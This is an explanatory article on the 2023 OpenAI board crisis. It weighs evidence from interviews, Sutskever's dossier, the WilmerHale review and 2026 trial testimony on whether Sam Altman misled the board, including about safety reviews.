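Pressure kept increasing on Monday, as venture capital investors explored legal action and Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI backer, called on Shear to quit. Late that night Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs, wrote to staff that the company was in "intense discussions" and that the parties would speak again in the morning. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) noted that Altman was back as chief executive by Wednesday 22 November but faced an internal investigation into his conduct.

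Employees got most of what they had asked for.

| Demand in the staff letter | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reinstate Altman and Brockman | Both returned to lead the company, but neither had a seat on the initial new board |
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left; D'Angelo stayed |
| Appoint two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the other new seat |

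D'Angelo had been looking for a compromise since at least Sunday, when Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and the three senior researchers who had resigned on Friday rejoined. Altman told staff that "we didn't lose a single employee". Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

The new directors also promised an independent review of what had happened. Taylor and Summers oversaw it, and on 8 December Taylor announced that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

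The review and Altman's absence from the board left some check on him, but he had a say in who might join it. In a group text that November, he discussed candidates for a new board with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to one candidate, the former Google Cloud chief executive Diane Greene, GeekWire reported when the names became public at the trial.

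## Does later evidence support the memo's charge?

Whether Altman misled the directors is a separate question from whether they had good enough reason to dismiss him and whether they handled the dismissal well. Most of the evidence that has emerged since 2023 concerns whether he misled them. It comes mainly from a 2024 interview with Toner, a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, and *Musk v. Altman*, in which the people involved testified under oath.

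### What the directors say Altman kept from them

Toner gave her account, though not under oath, in a May 2024 episode of the podcast The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post that examines her claims one at a time.

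Her best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the directors learned about on Twitter. Altman appears to accept this. He said OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had "talked a lot with our board" about a plan for future releases. Employees didn't expect much either. When some of them bet on its first-week user count, the highest guess was 100,000.

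As of 2024, nobody had pointed to a rule requiring Altman to report a launch of this kind, so his silence doesn't show that he meant to deceive anyone. But it is relevant to the board's ability to supervise the company, because the directors had no chance to ask questions about what became its most important product, and Altman evidently didn't think they needed one.

Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. The fund held $175 million, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book. OpenAI accepts that he owned it, but said in February 2024 that putting it in his name had been the quickest way to get started, that it had always intended the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no personal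 investment or financial interest in the fund. By April he no longer owned it.

Even if OpenAI's explanation is right and Altman gained nothing from the fund, directors who counted him as independent would still have wanted to know that he legally owned it. The forum post found no public statement in which he denied having any financial interest, only statements that he had no equity in OpenAI. That part of Toner's charge therefore depends on what he told directors in private.

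The allegations about safety reviews are more serious, because outside directors had few other ways to find out what the reviewers had decided. Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they were working. Hagey later reported a specific case from the winter of 2022, in which Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner learned that it had approved only one.

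Hagey relied on insiders for this, and the committee's own records would be the best evidence. If those records confirm Toner's version, Altman told his directors something untrue about a safety decision, though he may have been careless or misinformed rather than lying. Either way, the directors would have believed that two features had passed a review when they had not. This allegation comes closest so far to showing how Altman's conduct could have stopped them from supervising the company.

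Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman didn't tell the board. TheZvi, in *OpenAI #12*, a newsletter sympathetic to the old board, goes further, writing that Altman allowed the test. If Altman knew about the breach and kept quiet, he hid the failure of a safeguard the directors were relying on, but he is much less to blame if Microsoft acted alone and he found out late. Neither summary of Hagey's reporting gives the date he learned of it, or a reply from him about the test or the GPT-4 approvals. His 2024 denial was a response to Toner's interview, in which she mentioned neither.

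The remaining allegation concerns Toner's board seat. In October 2023 she published a co-written paper that seemed critical of OpenAI and more favorable to its rival Anthropic. Altman wanted her off the board. According to TheZvi, he told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave. The New York Times, citing people with knowledge of the conversations, reported that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when other directors asked her. The Wall Street Journal's sources said more mildly in 2023 that Altman had "left a misleading perception" of another director's opinion. Directors compared notes on what he had told each of them, but as of 2024 nobody had published those notes.

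In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he had thought Toner's article "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave, and had supported the idea at least once. Some of the opposition to Toner was therefore real, but Altman is accused of inventing McCauley's.

OpenAI has disputed the directors' account of these conversations. Altman came closest to admitting any of this when he offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, though he may have offered only because he wanted his job back. If the allegation is true, he used false information to try to change who supervised him, which would be a very clear example of what the directors were complaining about. Their distrust must have begun earlier, though, because Toner said they were already talking "pretty seriously" about firing him when it happened.

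### The Sutskever dossier

By then Sutskever had described his own concerns to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page document. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

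In the partial *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that he sent his document only to the outside directors, using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

One section of the dossier concerned Altman's alleged lie to Murati about a lawyer's opinion on a safety review. Others concerned "pitting people against each other" and "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave Altman feedback. In another episode, Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Much of this concerns Altman's treatment of his executives, so it supports the memo's broad complaint about his "behavior" more directly than the complaint about his dealings with the board. Still, the directors could reasonably doubt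 that someone who misled his deputies would be honest with the board.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who had been unhappy for at least a year. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she complained that "constant panic" over projects and people "generates chaos and churn", according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. She also asked him to bring his concerns directly to her so that she wouldn't hear them from others. She wrote this long before the dismissal, so she can't have been trying to justify it, but her complaints were about bad management, not dishonesty.

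In 2024 Murati's lawyer denied that she had approached the board to get Altman fired, and Murati said she had given feedback only when directors asked for it. Sutskever later testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since she could have discussed it with Sutskever without going to the directors. Still, she was a much more active source than her statement suggested.

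Sutskever had checked very little of what Murati gave him. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the people named in the dossier, including Kwon, Lightcap and Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. He had spoken to none of them about it. "It didn't occur to me," he said, adding that he had "fully believed" Murati. He had suggested in the dossier that the directors might want to talk to certain people, but he didn't know whether they had.

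The directors were evidently relying partly on hearsay. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. Toner repeated on the podcast that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Its co-founder Paul Graham then denied it, saying Y Combinator had asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A mistake about Y Combinator wouldn't make the screenshots false, however.

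Reports give the dossier's length as either 52 pages or about 70. The 52-page document is about Altman and became an exhibit in the lawsuit. The figure of about 70 comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which described internal messages, documents and photographs compiled by Sutskever and others. Sutskever also sent the board a similar, separate document about Brockman. The 70 pages probably include it, but this is an inference.

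Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that Farrow and Marantz called the material they had seen "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". It included memos by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. His complaints are useful because he had no vote in the dismissal, though he runs a competitor. The Sutskever material in the article is evidence the directors already had in 2023, so it can't independently confirm their charge.

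### Testimony at the trial

Murati testified first-hand to a claim that the dossier had made second-hand. In a video deposition played in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviewed models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

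This is probably the best-supported falsehood attributed to Altman. Murati heard the statement herself, checked it at the time and described it under oath, and Sutskever had included her screenshots about it in the dossier. Murati didn't think Altman had misunderstood the lawyers, though he could have. But he said it to her, not to the directors, so it only indirectly supports a charge about his "interactions with the board".

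Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. Sutskever said in his deposition that he didn't know whether it had gone through one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, told the jury that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer, who was being paid $1,500 an hour, was working from facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his opinion is relevant to how serious the conduct would be but not to whether it happened.

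McCauley came closest to repeating the memo's charge under oath. She testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described Altman's lies and resistance to oversight, complaints from senior managers, and "repeated crisis events". The directors were also hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner also testified to his "resistance of board oversight".

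Murati's concerns were narrower. She called them "completely management related", but also objected to Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). That habit would be a serious problem on a board, because directors need to know they are all hearing the same facts.

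Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the dossier. He said he had later backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had some reason to soften his testimony about Altman. In his deposition he said that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that this interest had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He may also have had a reason to be critical, because he had since founded his own AI company.

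Altman testified on 12 May. Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and after a pause he said, "I think so." Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he wasn't aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* also quotes him as saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board".

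That is mainly a denial of intent. Even if the jury had believed all of it, the directors might still have received wrong or incomplete information from him, so it is a better answer to a charge of dishonesty than to one of poor transparency.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because the statute of limitations had expired before Musk sued, so it never had to choose between these accounts. His case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the verdict neither supports nor undermines what the four directors told staff in 2023.

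### Did Altman's conduct justify dismissal?

WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for OpenAI's new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It also found that the Friday announcement had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This supports the directors' sincerity, and it applies almost equally to the Sunday memo, which made nearly the same charge. But confirming what the directors' reasons were does not show that those reasons were good.

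WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, since a board may be free to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. The forum post on Toner's interview suggests that "mandate" probably meant "legally mandate". If so, we can infer very little from the phrase about whether keeping him would have been wiser.

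The new directors took the findings as grounds for keeping Altman. They expressed full confidence in him and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. Taylor also told reporters that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith", according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. He was therefore not accusing the old board of inventing its complaint.

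Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI never explained what had caused the loss of trust. Toner and McCauley objected in The Economist that the company had given few specifics and had not made the report available to employees, the press or the public. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

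The objection is fair, because the new board was asking people to accept its verdict on Altman without seeing the evidence. However, companies often keep internal investigations private, and the two former directors had themselves published few specifics in November 2023. The New Yorker later reported that no written report had come out, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that new directors received oral briefings on the investigation, but a person involved disputed this.

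The case for dismissal depends heavily on which allegations are true. The ChatGPT launch alone would be a poor reason to fire anyone. TheZvi argues that lying to directors about one another to gain control of the board is enough by itself, "pretty much no matter what". That is persuasive if Altman knew his claim about McCauley was false. False information about safety approvals would also be a strong reason, because the directors' main job was to see that OpenAI kept to its mission. Toner conceded that Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any single case, but said that after years of such cases the board could no longer rely on what he told them.

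In her interview, Toner also partly answered whether the directors had tried milder measures, a question they had left open when they called dismissal the "only path". She said they had been trying to set up better structures and processes before the autumn of 2023. In October, she said, two executives told them that giving Altman feedback was pointless and that he would not change. The executives were almost certainly Murati and Sutskever. Her account is some evidence that the directors had tried alternatives, but she gave no details of what they had set up or how Altman had got around it.

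### How the directors handled the dismissal

WilmerHale was more critical of the process. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling important stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. They had believed removing him would ease the company's management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

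Toner defends the board by saying it had to act in secret. If Altman had had any inkling of its plans, she said, he would have done everything in his power to undermine the board before it could fire him, so it told almost nobody except its lawyers. He organized his return so quickly that this fear looks reasonable. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why the board had no fuller case ready once secrecy no longer mattered.

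The directors were also divided after the dismissal. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic, while the others were "a lot more supportive." He recalled that Toner was the most supportive. He also identified her as the director who told executives that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but he didn't think the situation was that extreme.

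Checking the dossier with Kwon and Lightcap beforehand would have carried some risk, since they worked for Altman and might have warned him. But the directors could have asked them on Friday afternoon, once Altman knew. Kwon could have said whether he had ever cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip its safety review.
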